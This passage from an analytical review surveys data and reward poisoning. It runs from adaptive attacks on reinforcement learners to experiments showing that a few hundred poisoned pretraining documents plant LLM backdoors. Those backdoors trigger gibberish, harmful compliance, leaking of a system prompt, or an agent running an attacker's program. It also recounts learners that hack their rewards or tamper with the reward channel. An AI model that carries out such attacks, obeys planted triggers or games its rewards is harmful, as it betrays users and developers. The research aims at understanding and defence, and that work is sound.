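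Their theorem is that the two adversaries are equivalent if the learner can collect more data. If a learner withstands the oblivious adversary, then a version of it that draws a much larger sample, picks *n* examples at random and trains only on those does about as well against the adaptive adversary. Roughly speaking, the adversary has to make his changes without knowing which examples the learner will keep, so most of what he learned by reading the data is no use to him.

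The result covers many kinds of attack. For each kind, Blanc and Valiant assign a cost to turning one example into another and give the attacker a fixed budget. If an attacker can change only labels, any other change has infinite cost. Other attackers can only add examples, or only delete them. In every case, an attacker who reads the data first has little advantage over one who doesn't, and Blanc and Valiant conclude that keeping a data set private adds little robustness. The same holds for any yes-or-no test of the trained system, such as whether the robot passes a particular door, so a tenant trying to change that outcome gains little by reading the whole log first.

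The learner pays for this in data. If the original learner needs *n* examples, the proof asks for a sample on the order of

*n*⁴(ln *k*)²/γ⁴,

where *k* is the number of values to which the adversary can change an example and γ is the difference in outcomes that the developer will tolerate. For *n* = 1,000, the first factor alone is a trillion. Better proofs may reduce the figure, but Blanc and Valiant show that some tasks do need a much larger sample.

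One of these tasks is to estimate the size of a hidden group. Suppose an engineer wants to know how many people, out of a million possible names, receive parcels, and each entry in her log is equally likely to name any recipient. Names repeat sooner when there are fewer recipients, so she can use the repeats to estimate the number. If an attacker must choose which names to delete before seeing the log, she needs on the order of 1,000 entries, ignoring constants and logarithms. If he can read the log first, she needs on the order of a million, because he can find and delete the few repeats in a small log.

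Blanc and Valiant also mention a later result by other researchers, for a task with infinitely many possible examples, in which extra data never closes the gap. A learner can succeed with a finite sample if the attacker must choose his additions before seeing the data, but no finite sample is enough if he sees the data first.

The theorem strongly supports treating an attack on fixed data as a kind of shift, at least when data are plentiful. An engineer who has only one log and cannot get another is in a worse position, because an attacker who has read that log may do harm that no shift of the same size would do. The theorem also shows that the worst informed attack is roughly as harmful as the worst shift of the same size. It does not show how much more harmful these are than the shifts a developer is likely to meet by chance.

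### One remedy for several causes

If an attack on fixed data only shifts the data distribution by a bounded amount, a defence against every shift of that size should also work against the attack. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt, 2019) constructs such defences. It treats outliers, measurement errors and malicious changes as one problem, and assumes only that there is a limit on the distance between the distribution of the honest data and the distribution the learner sees. It also defines oblivious and adaptive corruption, and notes that they become identical with infinite data.

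Limiting the distance isn't enough by itself. Suppose the engineer wants the average delivery time and the tenant controls 1% of the entries. The tenant can move the average as far as he likes by entering large enough times. Zhu and colleagues therefore also assume that the honest data is resilient, meaning that deleting any small share of it moves the average only slightly. The engineer looks for a resilient distribution close to the corrupted data and uses that distribution's average.

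To see why this works, suppose the tenant has altered 5% of the entries, and that deleting any 10% of the honest data would move the average by at most half a minute. The honest distribution is then resilient and lies within 5% of the data the engineer sees. She picks a distribution that is equally resilient and also within 5% of that data. The two distributions are within 10% of each other, so deleting 10% of either can leave the same common part. The average of that part is within half a minute of both distributions' averages, so the engineer's answer is within one minute of the truth. This argument does not depend on why the entries are false.

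Zhu and colleagues extend the method from averages to other tasks, including linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. They also cover corruption that changes every entry slightly, as when a badly set clock shifts every timestamp. Total variation distance is a poor measure of this corruption because it counts an entry as changed however small the change. They instead use Wasserstein distance, the average distance the data would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Some error usually remains however much data the learner has, and its size depends on the amount of corruption.

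For quantities like these, poisoning passes the remedy test, because the engineer can use the same defence against the faulty clock, careless staff and the tenant. She does need to know that the honest data are resilient and that the corruption stays within the limit, but she can't establish either for certain from the log. The data may look resilient because the tenant deleted the unusual entries. She could test a faulty clock to work out how large its errors are, but with the tenant she depends on having kept him out of most of the log.

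### When the attacker also chooses the input

The bound on average error is much less useful against a backdoor attack. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on a billion examples, and an attacker has planted a thousand of them, each with a trigger and a false label. Then η is one in a million, and the average error on honest data can exceed the error on the poisoned data by at most one in a million. The bound still holds even if the classifier fails on every input that contains the trigger, because honest inputs almost never contain it and those failures hardly affect the average. Only experiments can show whether a real model would learn from so small a share, but the bound does not rule it out.

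The same point follows from applying the bound to triggered inputs alone. Let *s* be the probability that an honest input contains the trigger. Failures on such inputs are part of the total error, so the error rate among them is at most

(error on *P* + η)/*s*.

If the error on *P* is zero and one honest input in a hundred contains the trigger, at most 0.01% of those triggered inputs can produce errors. If only one in a million contains it, the formula gives a limit of 100%, which is no protection. When the trigger is a red umbrella in the lobby, *s*, the share of honest inputs that contain it, may be zero until the tenant brings one.

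Learning theory normally treats errors on rare inputs as acceptable. Kearns and Li remark that a learner can in effect ignore examples that are very unlikely to appear in training, because they contribute almost nothing to its error. That is reasonable if the inputs in use come from the same source as the honest training data. Papernot and colleagues warn about cases where they do not, because a classifier with perfect accuracy can still be wrong about many inputs that have zero probability, and an attacker can find those inputs.

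Liu and colleagues define a backdoor by accuracy on clean inputs and by the attacker's success on triggered ones. Neither measure depends on how often the trigger appears in use, so an attacker can score well on both while the average error barely changes.

A backdoor is still a distributional shift. The learner trains on (1 − η)*D* + η*Q* and is then used on (1 − τ)*D* + τ*R*, where *R* is a distribution of triggered inputs and τ is their share. The distance between the two is at most η + τ. But on the day the tenant stands in the lobby with his umbrella, every delivery is triggered, so τ is 1 and the bound allows the robot to fail every time. He needed to poison only a tiny share of the training data because he could choose *Q* and *R* together.

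An accidental flaw in the log would usually need a coincidence to have the same effect. Suppose a million objects are equally likely to appear in the lobby, and a flaw in the log has linked one of them to the wrong route. If somebody then leaves an object there, and the choice of object is independent of the flaw, the chance that it is the linked object is one in a million. The tenant knows which object he put in the log, so he can bring that one.

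A flaw in the training data and its reappearance in use needn't be independent. A smudge on the robot's camera could appear in the training pictures of one corridor and still be there when the robot goes into use. The robot might then identify every smudged picture as that corridor, so the smudge would act like a backdoor trigger. But the smudge will also appear in the pictures that the engineer sets aside for testing. If it affects one picture in a thousand, a random test of 3,000 pictures has a 95% chance of including at least one smudged picture. The tenant whose umbrella is the trigger, however, can leave it at home until the tests are over, so no number of tests on ordinary deliveries will include it.

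## Theory of learning by trial and reward

A log is complete before training starts and the learner can't change it, whereas a robot that learns by trial partly chooses its own data. If the robot stops using a corridor, it also stops collecting data about that corridor, so a wrong estimate can persist after its cause is gone. An attacker who is in the building during training can also watch the robot and time his interference to match its actions.

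### Changing the problem the robot solves

Researchers usually model the surroundings of such a learner as a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function *R*, transition probabilities *P* and a discount factor γ. For the delivery robot, a state might be a junction and an action a choice of exit. *R*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and *P*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the probability that the action leads to state *s*′. A discount factor below 1 makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and the learner looks for the policy that earns the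 most reward.

The attacker has a target policy, such as always passing the tenant's door. He replaces *R* and *P* with versions that make this policy the best one. The robot then solves the altered MDP, perhaps perfectly, instead of the real one.

A constructed example with two corridors shows both kinds of change. Corridor A takes the robot 4 minutes, and corridor B, which passes the tenant's door, takes 6. If the tenant blocks A with a trolley on a share *p* of the training runs, adding 5 minutes each time, A takes 4 + 5*p* minutes on average, which is more than 6 once *p* is above 0.4. This changes the transitions, because entering A now sometimes leads to a wait. He could instead change the reward by pressing the approval button whenever the robot uses B. If each press is worth more than 2 minutes to the robot, B again looks better.

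If builders had blocked A on the same runs as the tenant did, the robot's records would have been identical, so the trolley attack passes the mechanism test for distributional shift.

To make B more attractive, the tenant has to keep pressing the button for as long as the robot keeps learning. Making A less attractive takes less work, because he has to act only when the robot tries A, which it does less and less. In Rakhsha and colleagues' attacks on a robot that is still learning, the attacker therefore leaves the feedback for his preferred actions alone. They prove that if the learner comes to deviate only rarely from its best policy, the attacker's average effort per step falls towards zero. However, an attacker can't always succeed by changing transitions alone. If a trolley added only 1 minute, A would never take more than 5 minutes, and no number of blockages would make B look better.

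Planning such an attack takes less computing than the number of possible policies suggests. A building with ten junctions and three exits at each has 59,049 possible policies, and the attacker wants his target policy to beat all the others by some margin. Rakhsha and colleagues show that he needs to check only the 20 policies that differ from the target at a single junction. Their attacker knows the whole MDP but not the learner's algorithm. Knowing the whole MDP is a strong assumption in general, though it is more plausible for a tenant who knows the corridors of his own building.

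*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that alters a learner's rewards one step at a time. The learner uses Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table with an entry *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each state *s* and action *a*. Each entry estimates the discounted reward that will follow from taking that action in that state.

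1. In state *s*, the robot usually takes the action with the highest estimate. With a small probability it picks an action at random, so that it keeps exploring.
2. The environment moves the robot to a new state *s*′ and produces a reward *r*.
3. The attacker sees the states, the action, the reward and the whole table of estimates. He changes the reward to *r* + δ, where δ can be no larger than Δ in either direction.
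4. The robot updates its estimate and continues from *s*′.

The update replaces *Q*(*s*, *a*) with

(1 − α)*Q*(*s*, *a*) + α(*r* + δ + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)).

The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the last term is the best estimate from the new state. Because of that term, a false reward also changes the estimates for earlier states. Once the tenant's door has a high estimate, the junction before it gets a higher estimate too.

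### False rewards from any source

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) provides the best formal case for treating false feedback as reward hacking. It adds a corruption function *C*ₛ to the MDP. If the true reward in state *s* is *r*, the learner observes *C*ₛ(*r*), which equals *r* where the feedback is honest.

Everitt and colleagues' examples include a boat in a racing game that circles in a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points while it loses every race. In another, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. In a third, an agent takes over its own reward channel. The first is a badly specified reward, the second a faulty sensor and the third tampering by the learner, but their model represents all three as states where the observed reward is too high.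 They remark that the source of the corruption is unimportant in the standard version of the model.

None of the paper's numbered examples has an outside attacker, but the tenant with the button fits the formalism. Outside his door, *C* turns any true reward into full approval. Because the formalism includes both an observed and a true reward, it also removes the earlier difficulty of deciding whether the stated reward is the button press or the rule behind it. It could describe false ratings of a language model's answers in the same way.

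Without some limit on the corruption, no learner can be sure of doing well. The proof assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and pairs each possible world with a mirror world, where every state's true reward is 1 minus its reward in the first. The corruption also differs between the two worlds, so that the robot observes the same rewards in both and therefore behaves the same way. Over *t* steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to *t*, so it can do well in one only by doing badly in the other. A policy's regret is how far its true reward falls short of the best policy's. Everitt and colleagues conclude that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the worst policy's. For the delivery robot, approval at the tenant's door might be honest praise for a good route or false praise for a bad one, and the robot cannot tell which from anything it observes.

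A learner can fail even when the number of corrupt states is limited. Everitt and colleagues construct cases with *n* risky states, at most two of them corrupt, in which an ordinary learner's average regret approaches 1 − 1/*n* per step. With 100 risky states, that is a loss of 99% of the highest possible reward. A more careful agent, which uses observed reward only as evidence about true reward, does equally badly. An ordinary learner learns a state's reward only by visiting that state, so observations from other states cannot contradict a false reward.

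The solution is to let the learner get reports about a state from other places. The house robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. Suppose at most *q* places give false reports. Everitt and colleagues prove that a learner can work out the true rewards if, for every state, it can get a report either from a place known to be safe or from more than 2*q* places. With *q* = 2, five places are enough, because at least three of the five reports will be true.

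This remedy should work against the tenant as long as he controls only the button near his door, but *q* is hard to choose. Everitt and colleagues think a limit is natural for sensor faults, which depend on where the robot is, but suggest that other sources of error may need different assumptions. A short circuit in the shower doesn't tend to spread to the kitchen, but a tenant who discovers that the robot polls five places has a reason to tamper with three of them, which would give him a majority.

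When the robot can't gather other reports, it can stop seeking the highest observed reward. Everitt and colleagues study a quantilising agent, which picks at random from all the states whose observed reward is above some threshold. They tested it on a small grid with four good tiles, each with a reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. After a million steps, Q-learning had an average observed reward of 0.92 and an average true reward of 0.009. One version of the quantilising agent averaged a true reward of 0.765, though results varied widely between runs.

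This randomness helps because a learner that maximises observed reward seeks out the corrupt states. Everitt and colleagues point out that the randomness would achieve nothing if those states were distributed at random. In the fixed log, an accident could hit the worst place only by chance, whereas the tenant could search for it. In reward hacking, the learner does the searching, so a single sensor fault can do as much damage as a deliberate attack. This makes reward hacking much more like poisoning than random label errors are.

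The formalism covers less of the trolley attack. While the trolley stands in A, the robot really is slow there, and every reward it observes is correct. The transitions differ between training and use, but the corruption function does not affect transitions. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the corruption in a given state never changes, and leave a changing corruption function as an open question. Their assumption does not fit a tenant who decides when to press the button by watching what the robot has learned.

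### Attackers who watch the learner

The constructed example shows what watching adds. Suppose builders blocked A during training, so the robot now uses B. An engineer who expects such accidents can make the robot retest A on 5 of every 100 trips and judge A by the average of those 5. Once the builders leave, each retest takes 4 minutes and the robot goes back to A.

The tenant can defeat this remedy with three blockages if he watches for the robot to turn towards A and rolls his trolley out in time. The retests then take 9, 9, 9, 4 and 4 minutes, an average of 7, so the robot stays on B. Three blockages at random among the 100 trips would affect 0.15 retests on average, and the chance that all three would fall on retests is about 1 in 16,000. A tenant who couldn't see the robot coming would have to block A during about half of the trips for an even chance of blocking three retests.

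If the robot had tried A on all 100 trips, the tenant would have needed 41 blockages. The engineer's schedule is an efficient way to find out that the builders have gone, but it lets a few observations decide the result, and the tenant can choose which ones to spoil. With 50 retests he would need 21 blockages, so extra testing makes the attack harder without ruling it out.

An accident can also coincide with the retests. If the robot always retests A at eight in the morning, when the cleaner always leaves a trolley there, the robot will stay on B. The engineer can solve that by choosing the retest times at random, but this does not help against a tenant who waits until he sees the robot.

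Zhang and colleagues study this advantage in general. In a non-adaptive attack, the false reward depends only on the state, the action and the next state. In an adaptive attack, it also depends on the robot's current estimates. The difference matters because the robot has to reach a place before it can learn what to do there. A non-adaptive attacker can attach a bonus to an action at the far end of the building, but may then wait a long time for random exploration to bring the robot there.

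The adaptive attacker leads the robot to the target states one at a time, beginning with the one farthest from the robot's starting point. He adjusts the rewards on the way so that each move towards that state looks best. Once the robot has learned the action he wants there, he turns to the next state, without disturbing what the robot has already learned. Zhang and colleagues prove that on grid-like maps the number of steps this takes grows only polynomially with the number of states. The proof assumes that the attacker can make large changes to the rewards and cares about only a few states.

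The paper constructs a non-adaptive attack and proves an upper limit on the number of steps it needs. That limit grows exponentially with the number of states. The abstract makes the broader claim that non-adaptive attacks require exponentially many steps. An upper limit for one attack does not prove that every such attack is slow, so part of that claim rests on experiments.

In the main experiment, the robot moves left or right along a chain of five states with a goal at one end, and the attacker wants it to walk into the wall at the other end. The non-adaptive attack needed 9,430 steps on average and the adaptive attack only 30.4, but these figures overstate the advantage of adapting, because the adaptive attacker could change each reward by up to 1 and the non-adaptive attacker by only 0.2. Zhang and colleagues also ran a fairer test in which both could change rewards by up to 2. As they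 lengthened the chain from 3 to 12 states, the number of steps needed grew roughly exponentially for the best non-adaptive attack they found, but linearly for the adaptive attacks. When they cut the limit to 0.1 on the five-state chain, adapting gave no advantage.

The result is evidence against treating all poisoning as a kind of shift. Blanc and Valiant's equivalence doesn't apply, because their attacker acts once on finished data, while this one influences which data the learner collects next. The attack could still fit Everitt and colleagues' model if the robot's whole table of estimates counted as part of the state. The corruption would then depend only on the state again, but the robot would hardly ever be in the same state twice, so a guarantee that relies on visiting every state would be of little use.

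Feedback can also respond to the learner without malice. Zhang and colleagues note that the same mathematics describes a teacher who adjusts rewards to help an agent learn faster. A well-meaning trainer who is mistaken about the best route could lead the robot past the tenant's door as efficiently as the tenant could. This is still an accident, but it needs a person who pursues a definite goal. A faulty sensor or a badly written reward is unlikely to produce the same sequence of rewards.

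### Limits on the attacker

Some robots are safe even from an attacker who watches everything. If he can change each reward by at most Δ, he can shift an estimate in the long run by at most

Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + … = Δ/(1 − γ).

The attacker can lower the value of the best action by that amount and raise the value of another by the same amount. Zhang and colleagues therefore prove that, under standard conditions on exploration and learning rate, Q-learning eventually finds the correct policy if Δ is less than (1 − γ)/2 times the smallest gap in value between the best action and the next best. With γ = 0.9 and a gap of 2, it does so for any Δ below 0.1. They suggest designing rewards so that good actions are worth much more than the alternatives. This works equally well against accidental changes to the rewards, because the proof allows any sequence of changes within the limit.

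In *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) study an attacker who must keep every reward between 0 and 1, so that a false reward always looks possible, and who does not alter the feedback for actions he wants. They show that in some environments this attacker cannot succeed by changing rewards alone. Suppose the robot can turn left towards a busy floor or right towards the tenant, who wants it to turn right. The tenant can cut the reward for turning left to zero. But if the robot still collects large genuine rewards on the busy floor, including for actions the tenant does not want to discourage, turning left remains the better choice.

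An attacker who can only replace the robot's actions also fails in some environments. An attacker who can change both actions and rewards always succeeds against any learner that is efficient in the usual sense, even without knowing the environment in advance. Whenever the robot chooses an unwanted action, he substitutes the one he wants and reports a reward of zero. Over *T* training runs, his total interference is on the order of √*T*, or about a thousand changes in a million runs, ignoring constants and logarithms.

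That amount of corruption is also close to the minimum an attack needs. Rangi and colleagues cite a learner called BARBAR-RL, from Chen and colleagues (2021), whose total regret is on the order of √*T* + *C*², where *C* is the total corruption. Over a million runs, a total corruption of 100 adds about 10,000 to the regret, or 1% of the number of runs. A total corruption of 1,000 adds about a million, as many as the number of runs, which makes the guarantee useless. The formula doesn't depend on who caused the corruption, so the same learner handles small faults and small attacks, but the tenant, unlike a fault, has a reason to go past 1,000.

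The environment may also protect the robot. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies linear MDPs, in which rewards and transitions depend on a list of features that different actions can share. It gives an exact test for whether an attacker can impose a target policy with tampering that becomes negligible per run. The test is whether some set of false rewards would make every target action strictly best while leaving the rewards for the target actions unchanged. If none would, even some standard learners with no special defence will resist any attack that small.

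Shared features can have this effect because feedback about one action also changes the estimates for others. In another constructed case, the robot predicts a corridor's reward by multiplying its brightness by a single weight. A has a brightness of 1, B has a brightness of 0.5, and the true weight is 1. The tenant wants the robot to use B but leaves B's rewards unchanged to save effort. Each trip through B then gives a reward of 0.5, from which the robot infers a weight of 1 and predicts a reward of 1 for A, so using B gives it more evidence for going back to A.

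Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also tried the test on more realistic environments by first learning an approximate linear description of each. Environments classed as robust were markedly harder to poison than those classed as vulnerable. The researchers caution that the guarantee may not hold in the original environment if it isn't linear.

This protection depends on the attacker wanting to save effort, so an environment that has it can still be vulnerable to an accidental fault, which persists without effort however much corruption it adds over time. Suppose a wiring fault in the brightness example reverses the sign of every reward. A then appears to earn −1 and B −0.5, so the robot calculates a weight of −1 and settles in B.

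### A defence that depends on intent

Some defences use the attacker's intentions. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the attacker makes the smallest change to the rewards that puts his target policy ahead of every alternative by a chosen margin. The learner sees only the poisoned rewards, but it can use this assumption to work out which true rewards are plausible. It then chooses the policy with the best guaranteed result across them.

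Suppose the robot has one decision to make, between A and B. After any poisoning, the rewards are 10 for B and 9 for A, and the robot knows that the attacker uses a margin of 1. B leads by exactly that margin, as it would if an attacker had stopped as soon as he had done enough. The smallest change that creates this lead, measured by the usual straight-line distance, raises B and lowers A by equal amounts. The true rewards for B and A could therefore be 10 and 9, 8 and 11, or any other pair reached by lowering B and raising A equally.

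If the robot always chose B, it could do arbitrarily badly. If it chooses A and B equally often, it averages 9.5 in all these cases, because the attacker took from A whatever he added to B. Banihashem and colleagues extend this reasoning to whole MDPs. They prove that their defence policy always does at least as well on the true rewards as it appears to do on the poisoned ones. It can still do much worse than the best policy. In a small example with four states, the defence policy scored 0.03 on the true rewards and the best policy scored 0.34, although the defence policy did much better than the one the attacker wanted.

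The defence can fail against an accident. Suppose the true rewards are 8 for B and 11 for A, and a faulty sensor adds 12 to B, so the robot observes 20 and 11. An attacker who wanted a margin of 1 would have made a smaller change, so the defence treats the rewards as genuine and sends the robot through B, where it earns 8. Banihashem and colleagues also have a version for an unknown margin, but the learner must still set an upper limit on the margin, and a fault can exceed any limit chosen on the assumption that an attacker changes the rewards as little as possible.

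A defence built for attackers can fail against accidents here, because an attacker with a goal and a budget leaves a recognisable pattern and a broken sensor need not. The usual worry in the remedy test is the opposite, that a defence built for accidents will fail against someone who adapts to it. An engineer who expected both attacks and broken sensors would need this defence alongside ordinary checks on the sensor.

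### Side effects in the same building

Remedies for side effects can stop an attack by coincidence. In the example with five retests, suppose people work along B and the engineer adds a penalty worth 3 minutes for disturbing them. A trip through B now counts as 9 minutes. The tenant's three blockages bring A's average to 7 minutes, so the robot returns to A. Even if he blocks all five retests, A averages 9 minutes and only ties with B.

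The engineer added the penalty to protect the people along B, but it also protects the robot from the tenant. It works by widening A's lead from 2 minutes to 5, much as Zhang and colleagues recommend. It would also protect the robot from builders who blocked three of the retests.

But suppose the offices along B are empty and the tenant only wants the robot to pass a camera that reads the labels on its parcels. The robot disturbs nobody, so it incurs no penalty. B counts as 6 minutes again, and three blockages are enough. A general penalty on changing the environment wouldn't help either, since the robot leaves the corridor as it found it. The engineer could add a penalty for exposing labels to cameras, but she would have to think of that harm first, and the tenant can look for a harm that her penalties don't cover.

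## Experiments with poisoned pretraining text

The average-error bound does not rule out a backdoor planted with one training example in a million. Experiments on language models now show that poisoning almost as small a share of the training data can be enough to plant one. Developers first train a language model on huge quantities of text, much of it from public websites where strangers can write. In this stage, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Later stages, called post-training, turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests.

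### Poison as a share of the text

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested whether poison in the pretraining text still has an effect after post-training. The researchers trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and poisoned 0.1% of the text. Three of their four attacks used a trigger, which made the model produce gibberish in one, repeat its private instructions in another, and comply with harmful requests in the third. The fourth had no trigger and gave the model a false belief, such as that California is larger than Texas, or a preference for one product over another.

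After post-training, every attack except the one on harmful requests still had a measurable effect. The gibberish attack lasted even when the poison made up only 0.001% of the pretraining text. Without the trigger, models poisoned this way wrote as coherently as clean ones.

For a model trained on a trillion tokens, 0.1% is a billion poisoned tokens. If attackers always needed to poison a fixed share of the data, developers would make the attack harder by training on more text. Zhang, Rando and colleagues could not test whether the required share is fixed, because they trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% was always 100 million.

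### The same number at every size

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Alexandra Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions, separates the effect of the share of poisoned documents in the training data from the effect of their number. The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for balancing model size against data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each set at random positions and trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

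The planted behaviour was again gibberish after a trigger. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 passages, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of the continuations, which is high when text is hard to predict. The continuations without the trigger were the control, since gibberish there would mean that the poison had damaged the model in general. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. By the end of training, the increase was above 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

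Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The table shows how small a share of the training text that is for models trained on the standard amount. The last column gives the number of poisoned documents an attacker would need to match the share in the smallest model's training text.

| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents needed for a constant share |
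|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

The experiment rules out a constant share over this range, but it doesn't prove that the number needed is exactly constant. Souly and colleagues tried only three numbers, and the smallest that works could lie anywhere between 100 and 250. It could therefore have grown by a factor of up to 2.5 between the smallest and largest models in the table, while the amount of text grew by a factor of 22.

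Larger models also tend to learn more from each example, so clean text might dilute the poison after all, but the model's greater size makes up for it. The runs on half and double the standard amount of text are some evidence against this. The attack worked about equally well across that fourfold range of text, with the model kept the same size.

Souly and colleagues also tested Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published copies from many points in its training. They resumed training from three of these copies, saved roughly a quarter of the way through, halfway through and almost at the end. This time the trigger was meant to make the model switch from English to German. All three copies learned the switch after about four batches of purely poisoned text (a batch is the set of examples used for one update of the model), however much clean text they had already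 trained on.

Four such batches contain about 4,000 poisoned samples, so 250 is not a universal figure. In other runs, the model needed more poisoned samples when each batch contained more of them. The researchers suggest that the model has to be updated on poisoned text a certain number of separate times. Poisoned documents scattered through a large corpus would meet that condition without extra effort from the attacker.

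#### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. They varied the data set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the attack's success again depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. According to a formula they fitted to the results, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 (3%) and about 34 in a set of 100,000 (0.034%). They caution that many other formulas would fit about as well.

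They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service to switch to German. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the fine-tuning set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, or the size of each adjustment to the model, mattered much more. When the researchers raised it sixteenfold, the number of poisoned examples needed fell from 90 to 20.

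### When clean text dilutes the poison

Enough correct labels will outweigh random errors, but ordinary text contains no information about what should follow a planted trigger. Suppose 250 entries in the delivery robot's log link a red umbrella in the lobby to the route past the tenant's door. Adding a million accurate entries with no umbrella in them would not contradict that link.

This is only a plausible explanation of the results, but it correctly predicts that dilution should work against poison that damages the model in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the pretraining text and compared each model with a clean one trained in the same way. They measured Δ, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, and found that it roughly follows a power law,

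Δ ≈ *C*ε^*a*.

If the loss varies smoothly with the poisoned share ε and the clean model is at its optimum, the exponent *a* should ordinarily be 2. Cutting the poisoned share to a tenth would then cut the damage to a hundredth. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues attribute this to rare examples that carry much of the useful signal. But as long as *a* is positive, a developer can expect adding clean text to reduce the damage from a fixed amount of poison, other things being equal.

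So an availability attack depends on the share of the training data that is poisoned, while a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents. Targeted poisoning without a trigger could have depended on either. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for one company over its rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, in models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters, trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to the answer that favoured the attacker's choice, and compared this with a clean model of the same size.

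The results are reported by the share of training text that was poisoned, but multiplying that share by the total number of training tokens gives the number of poisoned tokens. The 65-million-parameter and 709-million-parameter models are convenient to compare because one trained on about eleven times as much text as the other.

| Model size | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens (approximate) | Shift towards the attacker's choice |
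|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

In each pair, the shares of poisoned tokens differ by a factor of ten, but the shifts are close. The number of poisoned tokens therefore predicts the result much better than their share does, even without a trigger. Model size also differs within each pair, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that changed only the amount of clean text. Still, it suggests that a planted pattern can resist dilution without being secret. Few honest documents compare the same two companies, and those that do may disagree, so little clean text counteracts the poison.

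### Survival through post-training

Souly and colleagues tested whether further training removed the language-switch backdoor, but they did not put their gibberish models through post-training. After they trained the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, the trigger hardly ever worked. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples brought the trigger's success rate below 30%. This test favours the developer, because the extra training targeted the planted behaviour, and a real developer would not know that the behaviour involved German. More pretraining on clean text weakened the backdoor only slowly.

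The gibberish attack of Zhang, Rando and colleagues did survive post-training. At the lowest share of poisoned data, it used about a million poisoned tokens, only 2.4 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Souly and colleagues say it is still unknown whether their 250-document backdoor would survive realistic post-training, or how many documents an attacker would need for more complex behaviour.

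Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to work as agents that carry out tasks by issuing commands on a user's computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program of the attacker's choice. They poisoned only the pretraining text, then put the models through three clean stages of post-training.

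With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the backdoor survived. When the trigger was text that could appear in the user's own requests, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the harmful command on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle size and 13.1% for the smallest. A prompt counted as a success if the model issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. When the trigger was a rare string hidden in other material, even the largest model did so on only 10.5% of prompts.

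A share of 0.1% meant about half a million poisoned documents here. With 2,500 documents, the rare trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts, and with 50,000 it worked on 0.8%. Hu and colleagues attribute the lower rate at 50,000 to noise, since they trained only one model at each of these levels. The 2,500 documents were ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed for a gibberish backdoor, but they produced only a very weak backdoor for a harmful action. All the models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the experiment cannot show whether the number of documents required for such an action stays constant as the amount of training text grows.

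Hu and colleagues also credit Souly and colleagues with showing that pretraining backdoors survive post-training, but the tests on the language switch suggest that they do not.

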